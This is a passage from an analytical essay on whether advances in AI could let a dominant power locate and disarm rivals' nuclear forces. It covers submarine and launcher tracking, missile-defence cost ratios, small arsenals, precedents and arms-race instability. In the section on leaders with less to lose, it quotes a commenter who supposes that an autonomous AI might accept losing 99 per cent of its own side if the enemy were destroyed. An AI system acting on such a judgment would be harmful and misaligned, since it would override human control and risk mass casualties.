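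A weaker navy can keep its submarines close to home, as Russia and China do, and protect them with aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. It can also use underwater loudspeakers as decoys by playing recordings of a submarine. Stefanick expects AI to help the defending navy more than an intruder, because the defender can collect far more sound data in its own waters than the intruder can.

### Mobile launchers

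In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons, where an attacker can find them without AI. Once the launchers disperse, crews can hide them in tunnels or under bridges and move them at night or under cloud cover.

Winter-Levy describes finding dispersed launchers as a classic pattern-recognition problem. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers in public, which provides images for training software. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard. More recent sightings would also help. In the earlier example, reducing the age of a sighting from 30 minutes to six reduced the number of warheads needed from 25 to one. According to Pimpale, radar satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. Continuous coverage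 would close that gap, although a launcher could still move while the warhead was in flight.

He considers mobile launchers easier to find than submarines, and describes how the contest might go. The defender covers its patrol roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar. Cameras can see through the mesh, so the defender adds cloth. The attacker then uses lasers in orbit to detect leaking exhaust gas, and the defender has to seal these tunnels or run the trucks on electricity. The defender has now replaced a cheap force that could use any road with an expensive tunnel network whose location is known.

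The first steps in this sequence favour the defender. Pimpale thinks a state could put up mesh and deploy decoys within months, so he says an attacker would gain a lot by developing its satellites in secret. Thomas MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* argues that most studies assume crews will operate their launchers badly. It finds that simple changes in how crews operate could protect the missiles today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them into the near future. Li's older study of China's DF-31 missile, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that a proposed American space radar might not be able to keep track of the missiles if China took fairly simple precautions, but that the huge American arsenal might destroy them anyway.

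Decoys are especially useful to a small force. If a state has 20 real launchers and 180 decoys that look and behave the same, the attacker must strike all 200. At two warheads per target, that takes 400 warheads, more than a fifth of those the United States has deployed. AI might learn to tell real launchers from decoys by their weight, crews or radio traffic, but the defender could also use AI to make better decoys. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine", a view that appears in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

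### Silos

AI would help less against silos, which are already easy to find and destroy. It could still let an attacker use smaller warheads by improving guidance further. Pimpale estimates that a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo if it typically missed by 50 metres, and that 0.3 kilotons would be enough at 10 to 15 metres. He thinks an attack with warheads that small might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, mostly because it would produce far less fallout.

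A state with silos can dig more of them, leave some empty or launch on warning. AI would probably not make digging much cheaper for either side, since most of the cost is manual labour and materials. Launching on warning gets harder if missiles arrive sooner, for example from submarines close to the coast, but that threat does not depend on a breakthrough in AI. AI might help an attacker disrupt command and communications, although nuclear states build backups for these systems and nobody could fully test such an attack in advance.

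### Missiles in flight

Warheads that survive the first strike still have to get past interceptors. At present, cheap decoys could overwhelm American interceptors. AI could combine radar and infrared data to tell warheads from decoys, predict a missile's path, and speed up the decision to fire an interceptor.

Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. The software has to learn from examples of decoys, and adversaries have a strong incentive to hide their decoys or stage misleading missile tests. Engineers could train it on simulated decoys instead, but they might not find out whether the simulations were accurate until a war. Winter-Levy also suggests that the weaker side could bypass missile defences by smuggling bombs in, and cites Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons smuggled deep into Russia.

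Pimpale would rely on large numbers of interceptors as well as on telling warheads from decoys. He imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, with lasers to help identify the warheads. Few of these ideas are new, and he argues that cost has held them back more than physics has.

### The cost-exchange argument

His argument therefore depends on the cost-exchange ratio. Suppose one more missile costs a state $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must spend $10 for every $1 its opponent spends, so it will lose any arms race in which the two have equal budgets. If automated research cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only 10 cents for every dollar its opponent spends.

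But Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten, and his example needs a factor of 100. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. The example also assumes one interceptor per missile, whereas American crews would fire about four at every object that might be a warhead. The table shows the cost of stopping one $1 million missile.

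| Price of one interceptor | One shot at the warhead | Four shots at the warhead | Four shots each at the warhead and ten decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $440 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $4 million | $44 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $4.4 million |

Even after a hundredfold cut in price, the defender would spend more than four times as much as its opponent if it couldn't tell warheads from decoys. AI that could reliably identify the warhead would improve the ratio by a factor of 11, slightly more than the tenfold price cut would. The table excludes the price of the decoys.

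Even with cheap commercial rockets, the cost ratio for orbital interceptors was about 100 to 1 against the defender. A further tenfold saving from AI would still leave it at 10 to 1. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. The American Physical Society estimates that 400 interceptors would initially cost $20 million to $33 million each, at least 100 times as much. Pimpale expects cheap launches to explain part of the difference, but AI-aided manufacturing would have to explain most of the rest.

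**Labour.** Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production and launch costs, which make up the remaining 31 to 51 per cent, by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

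He expects cheaper components to provide some of that. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few sales. Large savings are plausible for specialised electronics, but much less so for rocket fuel, metal casings and the technicians who assemble them.

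The longer version forecasts that the price of a ground-based interceptor will fall from $70 million to about $3 million, a factor of 23. Pimpale thinks a company such as SpaceX could already build the same interceptor for perhaps a quarter of the price, so AI would account for only the remaining factor of about six. Each American interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million. With the silo included, the total would fall only from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of less than four, unless several interceptors could share a launch site.

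AI can design an interceptor and simulate its flight, but engineers still have to test whether the real one works. Pimpale accepts that even with unlimited AI, development would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. Cheaper test missiles would help, as would a government willing to tolerate more failures.

**Factories.** He calls mass production the central technical uncertainty in his forecast. Workers often know how to make a difficult part but haven't written it down, so AI developers have little to train on. He estimates that even with good enough AI, building an effective defence against a weakened retaliation would take three to five years.

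A lead in AI could make missile defence much cheaper, but a tenfold saving alone would not reverse the cost-exchange ratio. Reversing it would require far cheaper factories or a solution to the decoy problem, and probably both.

### What existed in 2026

Most of the systems in these forecasts do not exist yet, and some have never got beyond the laboratory.

| Weapon to find or stop | In use in 2026 | Planned or under development | Projected |
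|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Sonar on ships, submarines and the seabed | Better sonar software and underwater drones | Ocean-wide networks of satellites and drones |
| Mobile launchers | Radar and camera satellites, with gaps in coverage | An American satellite network to track moving vehicles, with a first launch in 2028 | Continuous coverage and lasers that detect exhaust |
| Silos | Accurate nuclear warheads | Improved guidance | Very small warheads that land within 10 to 15 metres |
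| Missiles in flight | 44 American long-range interceptors | Orbital interceptors, with flight tests from 2027 | About 100,000 orbital interceptors |

Armed forces already use AI to process surveillance data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a February roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists this among the uses of AI in nuclear operations. It also warns that AI may weaken some countries' ability to retaliate and push them to use their weapons before they lose them. Nobody outside government knows how much AI has improved American tracking of Chinese or North Korean launchers.

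AI is advancing faster than Pimpale assumed. He wrote that models in 2026 could reliably do software tasks lasting about an hour, and expected them to manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. By late 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research he describes may come several years earlier than he expected, but the satellites and interceptors would still take years to build.

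### Where the forecasters disagree

The two sides of this debate reach different conclusions but agree on several points. Pimpale accepts that finding submarines is very hard and that nets and decoys work, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will help an attacker find more weapons. All three expect attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other's moves.

Stefanick and Pimpale differ over how fast those responses would come. Stefanick assumes that the United States, Russia and China will improve their undersea technology in parallel, so that the navy defending its own waters keeps its natural advantages. Pimpale says Stefanick may well be right about that case, but thinks a country with much better AI could gain many years of technological progress on its rival and overcome each countermeasure before the next was ready. A new submarine would take at least five to seven years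 to build even with advanced AI, so a navy could not quickly replace one that had become easy to find.

An AI lead would have to last long enough to be turned into the ability to disarm a rival. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years with a sufficient lead, and put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026. If the lead stayed at seven months, China could have similar AI long before the United States was able to disarm it, and could use that AI to design decoys. Pimpale thinks AI that helps develop better AI could widen the lead. If he is right, the size of the lead in 2026 is weak evidence of its size in 2035.

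Winter-Levy and Lalwani both accept that a very rapid advance in AI could change their assessment. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states adapt. A rival would notice fleets of drones or thousands of new interceptors and could respond, but it might not notice that an intelligence agency had become far better at analysing its existing images.

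Forecasters also have to decide what to assume about future inventions. Winter-Levy at first sets them aside and considers improvements on what states already do. He later argues that even very powerful AI would have to obey the laws of physics, and cites Geist's suggestion that some tracking problems may be too hard to compute at all, though he isn't sure he would go that far. Stefanick and Sanchez also assess sensors that researchers can already describe.

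Pimpale also relies mostly on known technology. One exception is detecting submarines by the neutrinos their reactors give off. These particles can't be shielded because they pass through the sea, the hull and almost everything else. This also makes them so hard to detect that one Japanese detector uses about 50,000 tons of water. A recent experiment detected neutrinos from a reactor using a detector with only 3 kilograms of material. Pimpale thinks quantum effects might one day make detectors far smaller, but he calls this speculative and says nobody knows whether it is possible.

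No one can calculate the odds of an invention like that. It would be unreasonable to treat it as certain, because physics might rule it out and other inventions might help the side that is hiding. But leaving it out of a forecast for the next 20 years is also a strong assumption, especially as AI has begun to make discoveries in mathematics and physics. Stefanick's 20-year forecast is best read as assuming that no such invention appears.

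Even Pimpale's scenario does not require AI that is more intelligent than people. Its systems do most office work and programming, work around the clock and coordinate well. None of these forecasts therefore directly estimates what AI could do if it outperformed people at nearly all military research.

### An arsenal of 50

Most of this work is about the United States, Russia and China. Pimpale mostly leaves out the smaller nuclear powers and says that much the same methods would work against them. He names only Russia and China as having truck-mounted intercontinental missiles, although North Korea has them too.

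The same improvement in AI would hurt a small arsenal much more than a large one. Suppose an attacker finds 80 per cent of a state's launchers and destroys 98 per cent of those it finds, and half the surviving missiles get through its defences. AI then raises the share it finds to 98 per cent and lowers the share that gets through to 10 per cent. With one warhead per launcher, the averages are:

| | 50 launchers | 5,000 launchers |
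|---|---|---|
| Warheads surviving before the improvement | 11 | 1,080 |
| Warheads arriving before the improvement | 5 | 540 |
| Warheads surviving after it | 2 | 198 |
| Warheads arriving after it | 0.2 | 20 |

These percentages are invented. The large arsenal could still destroy 20 cities, but the chance that even one warhead from the small arsenal reaches its target falls from over 99 per cent to about 18 per cent, if each launcher's fate is independent of the others'.

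If AI does the searching, each launcher's chance of being found may not be independent of the others', because software that recognises one launcher will probably recognise others of the same type. A disguise that fools the software might also hide all 50 launchers. The usual remedy is to deploy several kinds of launcher, which is expensive for a force of this size.

The cost-exchange ratio gives a small state less protection than it gives a large one. Fifty missiles at $20 million each cost $1 billion. If defense costs 100 times as much as the missiles, stopping them would cost the United States $100 billion, which is less than the $185 billion the head of Golden Dome expects to spend over ten years. At 10 to 1, it would cost $10 billion. Stopping 5,000 such missiles at 100 to 1 would cost $10 trillion. Winter-Levy says the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000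 times the size of North Korea's, so they could afford to spend far more per missile than North Korea does.

Pimpale's 100,000 orbital interceptors also look more useful against a small arsenal. The physicists estimate that stopping one fast-burning North Korean missile takes 1,600 interceptors. A constellation of 100,000 could therefore stop about 62 missiles launched together, if it fired automatically and every interceptor worked. If commanders took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, it could stop about 27. The constellation would probably do little against shorter-range missiles aimed at Seoul, because their engines burn out sooner.

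Few small nuclear states can hide most of their warheads at sea. Britain can, but it has only one submarine on patrol at a time. In Stefanick's simplified search, an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding a lone submarine within 180 days, compared with a 77 per cent chance of finding all five if there are five. British submarines patrol the open Atlantic, where a search would take much longer. A state whose few submarines stayed near its own coast would have far less room to hide them. If their patrol area were 100,000 square kilometres, an attacker could cover it with 1,000 of the drones Stefanick imagined, instead of 100,000.

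A small state also has some advantages. It may need only one or two warheads to reach their targets, and its cheapest countermeasures don't need advanced AI. It can put up nets, dig tunnels, build dummy trucks and drive its launchers out of their garrisons more often. It might also use openly available AI models to design better decoys. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on such models and to be several years behind the leading countries. In late 2026 the best open models were only months behind the leading public models, although AI companies also had stronger unreleased models.

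A small state probably can't find out whether it needs these measures. It has few satellites or spies to show it how well a dominant power can track its launchers, and that tracking might improve through software alone. Since proof might not come before an attack, the state would have to disperse its missiles and build decoys early, on suspicion. Winter-Levy warns that some of these precautions, such as driving launchers faster or giving junior officers authority to fire, make accidents more likely.

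## Whether a lead in superhuman AI would free a dominant power to act

Suppose a dominant power is the first to get superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including military research and intelligence analysis. Suppose also that the military gains are large. The power's analysts believe they have found every launcher a weaker state owns, and its interceptors could probably stop most of the missiles that survived a strike. Its leader would still have to decide whether to attack, and might be able to dominate the weaker state without attacking.

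### Believing an AI's list of targets

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that a leader would act on such a list. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had seen through every decoy, and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons with no way to test that belief first.

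Checking the launchers the AI has found is much easier than checking whether it has missed any. If it lists 50 launchers, drones or spies can confirm that each one is there, but that doesn't rule out a fifty-first. A better test compares the list with independent information. Suppose agents in the weaker state report the positions of 20 launchers, and all 20 are on the list. A system that misses 14 per cent of launchers would pass that test one time in 20, and a list of 50 from such a system would leave out about eight. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 sightings without an error. The agents will also tend to see the launchers that are easiest to find, so they and the AI may both miss the best-hidden ones.

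The political scientist James Fearon argues more broadly, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that a disarming strike happens once and depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. AI might improve forecasts of whether a strike would succeed, but it would be very hard to tell whether they had improved. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist in advance. If a commander tosses a coin to choose where to send his launchers, no intelligence system can reveal their destination before the toss.

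But a leader may not wait for proof. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect people to hand more and more critical decisions to AI because those who refuse will fall behind competitors who don't. A president whose AI had been right about troop movements and missile tests for five years might well trust it about launchers too, even though that record is weak evidence that it would be right about them. Many respondents in the 2019 survey on North Korea already thought, without any encouragement from AI, that a strike would probably destroy every weapon. Lalwani and Fearon give a leader good reasons to doubt the list, but a weaker state cannot count on its adversary's leader being so careful.

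### What a 95 per cent success leaves behind

A "95 per cent effective" strike might have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every weapon and a 5 per cent chance of failing badly. If failure meant certain retaliation, the threshold p = B/D implies that a leader would attack only if he valued success at more than 5 per cent of the damage he feared.

The phrase can also mean that the strike destroys 95 per cent of the weapons almost every time. The table shows what would be left in that case if defences stopped nine in ten of the survivors and each warhead's fate were independent of the others'. Both rates are invented.

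| State | Warheads owned | Surviving | Arriving, on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 220 | 22 | Over 99.9% |
| China | 620 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| Pakistan | 170 | 8 or 9 | 0.85 | 57% |
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | 0.3 | 26% |

According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating, so "winning" the exchange would mean little. He contrasts this with damage limitation, the approach American governments have long preferred, under which losing 20 cities is far worse than losing two. He thinks the choice between the two views is political, and that no improvement in technology will settle it.

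The argument that even a very good strike would leave the attacker facing intolerable damage is much stronger for Russia and China than for North Korea. A president who thinks like Bundy would refuse a 26 per cent chance of losing a city, but one who believes in damage limitation might accept an expected loss of less than one city to end a serious threat.

### The monopoly that nobody used

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want another war or the blame for starting one. He adds that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority.

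The American nuclear monopoly is encouraging but limited evidence that a dominant power would hold back. The early American arsenal was small, and the Soviet army could have responded by seizing much of Western Europe, so an attack would have been risky even before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. Some people also wanted to attack while the monopoly lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise.

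Vietnam and Afghanistan show that it is hard to govern a country whose people resist. But a dominant power that only wanted to destroy a weaker state's missiles would not have to govern that state.

### How fast the other side can adapt

If AI progress becomes military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt, Winter-Levy expects periods when their weapons are exposed.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, argues that nuclear war has been avoided largely because weapons technology advanced slowly. It considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces,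 and the Soviets would have been strongly tempted to attack first. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to respond.

AI research is speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't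 fully check these conclusions.

The faster AI research goes, the more progress a fixed lead represents. If research goes twice as fast and the American lead stays at the seven months Pimpale estimated, China's lag equals 14 months of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Seven months would then equal almost six years of progress at the old pace, while a new missile submarine would still take at least five years to build.

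METR measured progress in AI, however, not in weapons. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before an armed force can use it. These steps delay the attacker's interceptors and drones as much as the defender's submarines. They matter least for software that analyses images the attacker already collects, and a rival might not notice such software.

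In 1949 British and American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened. A commentary from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, predicts that there will be no equivalent warning when a state first deploys superhuman AI, and that any decisive lead in finding an opponent's weapons will be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

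The size of a lead may matter more than who reaches superhuman AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that an AI at capability level 30 might dominate an adversary at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also doubt that a leader could keep a large lead, because AI companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking, so a small state might manage such a theft too. It would still need enough advanced chips to run the stolen model and people who could improve it.

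### Leaders with less to lose

A nuclear threat works only if the attacker's leader cares about the damage. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that AI could make a country much less sensitive to such damage, because AI systems and the automated industry they run can be spread over many sites, and surviving copies can replace those destroyed. The commenter adds that an AI making its own decisions might accept the loss of 99 per cent of its side if the enemy lost everything, since the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild.

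The essay agrees that leaders who tolerate risk and care mainly about the distant future would need a smaller lead before they attacked. A democratic government that cared about its citizens would have to be almost certain of success. The essay also raises the concern that once a government no longer needs its citizens' labour, it will have less reason to protect them.

Dispersed industry alone would not change the decision much. McNamara's standard for unacceptable damage counted both deaths and destroyed industry. If a leader gives the two equal weight, and dispersal removes the whole industrial loss, D falls by half. Deterring him would then take a 2 per cent chance of retaliation, where 1 per cent used to be enough. For him to accept the 26 per cent risk in the North Korean example, D would have to fall to a twenty-sixth of its old value, which could happen only if he had also stopped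 caring about most of the people in his cities.

In the short run, AI may even make the leading country more vulnerable to attack. A country whose economy and armed forces depend on a few data centres gives its enemies valuable new targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put such sites far from population centres, which would let an attacker destroy them while killing fewer people.

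### Dominance below the nuclear level

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure or with much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance itself, for example by finding every submarine or building a missile shield that stopped any retaliation, and could then decide its rivals' fate.

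An arsenal that prevents a strategic monopoly may do little to stop a rival from dominating below the nuclear threshold. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. They expect a nuclear state that loses the AI race to keep its own territory but lose proxy wars and influence abroad. In their example, the United States might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A small nuclear state usually has less influence abroad to lose, but more reason to fear sabotage and blockade at home.

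A dominant power could also advance by steps too small to justify nuclear retaliation, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls salami-slicing. The United States might gradually build an overwhelming conventional advantage around Taiwan while its propaganda persuaded the Chinese elite that a war would end in humiliation. Untraceable automated attacks might slow a rival's factories and military research, which would make the dominant power's next demand harder to resist.

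The losses add up even if no single one is worth fighting a nuclear war over. A state that would fight rather than lose half its power at once might still give up 5 per cent of its remaining power each time its adversary pressed. After 14 such losses, it would have less than half its original power.

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons limit this strategy. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding after it has lost on the battlefield, and it may care more about the outcome. He thinks AI could help a dominant power take marginal territory but could not make invading a nuclear state safe.

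His argument is convincing when the weaker state's survival is at stake, but much less convincing for a single small loss, where few would believe a high bid. To exploit this, the dominant power would have to know which losses the other side considers small. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that this is very hard to predict, because a leader might absorb great pain and then react violently to a minor insult. North Korea's 2022 law leaves the same doubt, because Kim could treat a crippling cyberattack as an attack on "important strategic objects", even if the attacker had meant to stay below the nuclear threshold.

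The essay suggests that superhuman AI might help a dominant power by predicting or manipulating the other leader. It predicts that AI persuasion will work well on people without AI help, but less well on leaders who have trustworthy AI advisers. Many small nuclear states might have no such advisers. Fearon considers near-universal mind control fanciful, and adds that if AI could achieve it, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems.

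### Safe from attack and still outgrown

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks the nuclear states by how hard their deterrents would be for the United States to overcome with a lead in AI. It ranks China as the hardest, although Russia has seven times as many warheads. China has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and keep improving its forces. The essay concludes that the United States would probably fail to overcome China's deterrent.

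Russia comes second, because it has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. In the essay's scenario, the United States and China fill their interiors with self-replicating factories while Russia's economic influence shrinks. Russia would have little left to bargain with except nuclear weapons, which are useful for only a few kinds of threat. The remaining nuclear states come last, because they have fewer warheads and most of them depend more on other countries. North Korea, for instance, gets coal and food from China.

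The economic gap between the United States and Russia could widen quickly without anyone attacking Russia. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. If AI let the American economy grow by 30 per cent a year while Russia's grew by 3 per cent (both rates are invented for illustration), it would be about 150 times the size of Russia's after ten years.

The Soviet Union is the essay's main precedent, because it collapsed without a military defeat, partly under the cost of an arms race with a richer rival. But Russia kept most of the Soviet weapons, and no one invaded it during or after the collapse. The arsenal may have protected the country from attack without protecting its government, alliances or place in the world.

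North Korea is a strong counterexample. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea, despite their wealth, can rarely make it do anything it is determined to refuse. A poor dictatorship can evidently survive for a long time after its rivals' economies outgrow its own, especially if a powerful neighbour helps feed it. A richer country whose people expect their lives to improve might be less stable if it fell as far behind.

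The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop AI and protect its forces. That is too pessimistic about small states, since tunnels, nets and decoys don't require advanced AI. The essay also treats the small nuclear states almost as one group, although Britain and France have a powerful ally and North Korea has treaties with Russia and China. The essay is probably right that a state without access to advanced AI would find it increasingly hard to guess what it had to hide from.

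### Checking the precedents

In nearly every case where a small arsenal seemed to restrain a stronger power, other conditions helped. The table lists the most important ones and how superhuman AI might affect them.

| Case | What helped to restrain the stronger side | Would superhuman AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| American monopoly, 1945–49 | Public opposition and dislike of another war | Not directly |
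| Cuba, 1962 | Imperfect intelligence | Possibly, if the leader trusted the AI |
| China, 1969 | The prospect of a guerrilla war and American opposition | Only in part |
| China from the 1970s | Hidden missiles and little American reason to attack | Possibly the concealment; the reason to attack might grow |
| Soviet missiles, 1950s onwards | Change slow enough to adapt to | Yes, if the lead were sudden and large |
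| France | An ally with thousands of warheads | No, unless the ally's weapons became vulnerable too |
| North Korea, 1994 and 2017 | Artillery near Seoul and South Korean opposition | Only in part |

AI would most weaken the precedent of the Cuban crisis, where imperfect intelligence helped deter an American attack. If the US Air Force could have promised Kennedy much better than the destruction of 90 per cent of the known missiles in Cuba, he would have had one less reason for caution, although Soviet forces elsewhere could still have retaliated. China's mobile missiles became a credible deterrent in the 1970s largely because outsiders could not reliably find them, so China's later safety also depends on its missiles staying hard to find.

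**Slow change.** A sudden lead in AI could end this condition for a small state before the state knew anything had changed. This would be less likely for China, which has its own AI industry and could copy or steal what it lacked. Even in the 1970s, when American submarines could often track Soviet ones, the Soviet Union had other weapons that would have survived.

Minimal deterrence depends on the stronger power's leader valuing its cities. This was true in every American case, and AI doesn't change it. It would stop being true only if automation changed what leaders cared about, or if a leader came to think that losing the AI race was worse than losing a city. Winter-Levy considers the second unlikely, because leaders know what nuclear war looks like and can only guess at life under a rival's AI.

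France could still rely on the American arsenal for protection as long as enough of it could survive an attack. South Korea is less certain to keep restraining Washington. It did so in 1994 because it would have suffered most from a war, but AI-guided strikes on North Korean artillery might make it feel safer. The Modern War Institute asks what would happen if superhuman tracking systems spread to South Korea, which already has plans to strike the North's missiles. South Korea could then press Washington to attack.

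The threat of guerrilla war would still discourage an invasion, though autonomous weapons could reduce the invader's casualties. It would do little to discourage an attack aimed only at missiles.

No dominant power has faced a nuclear-armed state with all four of these conditions missing. The precedents are therefore most useful for judging an AI lead that improves intelligence gathering but leaves the other conditions in place. They offer very little guidance about a lead that also arrives suddenly and is held by a leader who doesn't fear for his country's cities.

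### The danger before anyone can disarm anyone

Fear of a disarming strike could cause harm long before one was possible. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns there that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail. By the decision rule, that fear makes striking first more attractive to both sides.

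AI makes mistaken beliefs about relative strength hard to correct. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two of them may reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that its networks were already compromised. They think even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

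The simplest response is to build more weapons, as China has done partly because of American missile defences. A state can also shorten the time it needs to launch. Goldstein and Salib expect some governments to give more people the authority to fire, or to build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. They also imagine a weak state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by blowing up a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent, though a state with only 60 warheads might not have enough.

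Automatic launch systems add their own risk. If a system had a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of a mistaken launch within 20 years would be 18 per cent. A government should accept that risk only if it thought the system prevented a greater danger. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, which are also the most likely to overestimate that danger.

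Uncertainty can also make an attack less likely. The Modern War Institute suggests that if AI improves decoys and false signals as much as it improves detection, neither side may trust its information enough to strike first. But it expects the same uncertainty to encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying.

The race for AI may add to the pressure. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a contest in which the winner gains decisive dominance and the loser gets almost nothing. In the model, a catastrophe harms both sides equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out of each side's decision and a larger possible catastrophe does not slow the race. This result depends on the loser getting almost nothing, and Tan finds that a large enough share for the loser would remove the incentive to deploy unsafe AI early. A nuclear state that keeps its territory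 and government has kept a good deal, so governments would have less reason to rush if they believed that their arsenals would still protect them.

Leaders who do not believe it may try to stop a rival's project instead. Hendrycks and colleagues think such leaders might sabotage AI projects or attack data centres rather than accept permanent inferiority. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear state over apparently harmless research, but they think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

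*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to withstand a rival's sudden progress, whoever is ahead. For a small nuclear state, the equivalent would be a force that doesn't have to fire quickly. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. A false alarm in London therefore need not start a war, and the submarine could still retaliate if the prime minister were killed, provided the attacker had not found it.
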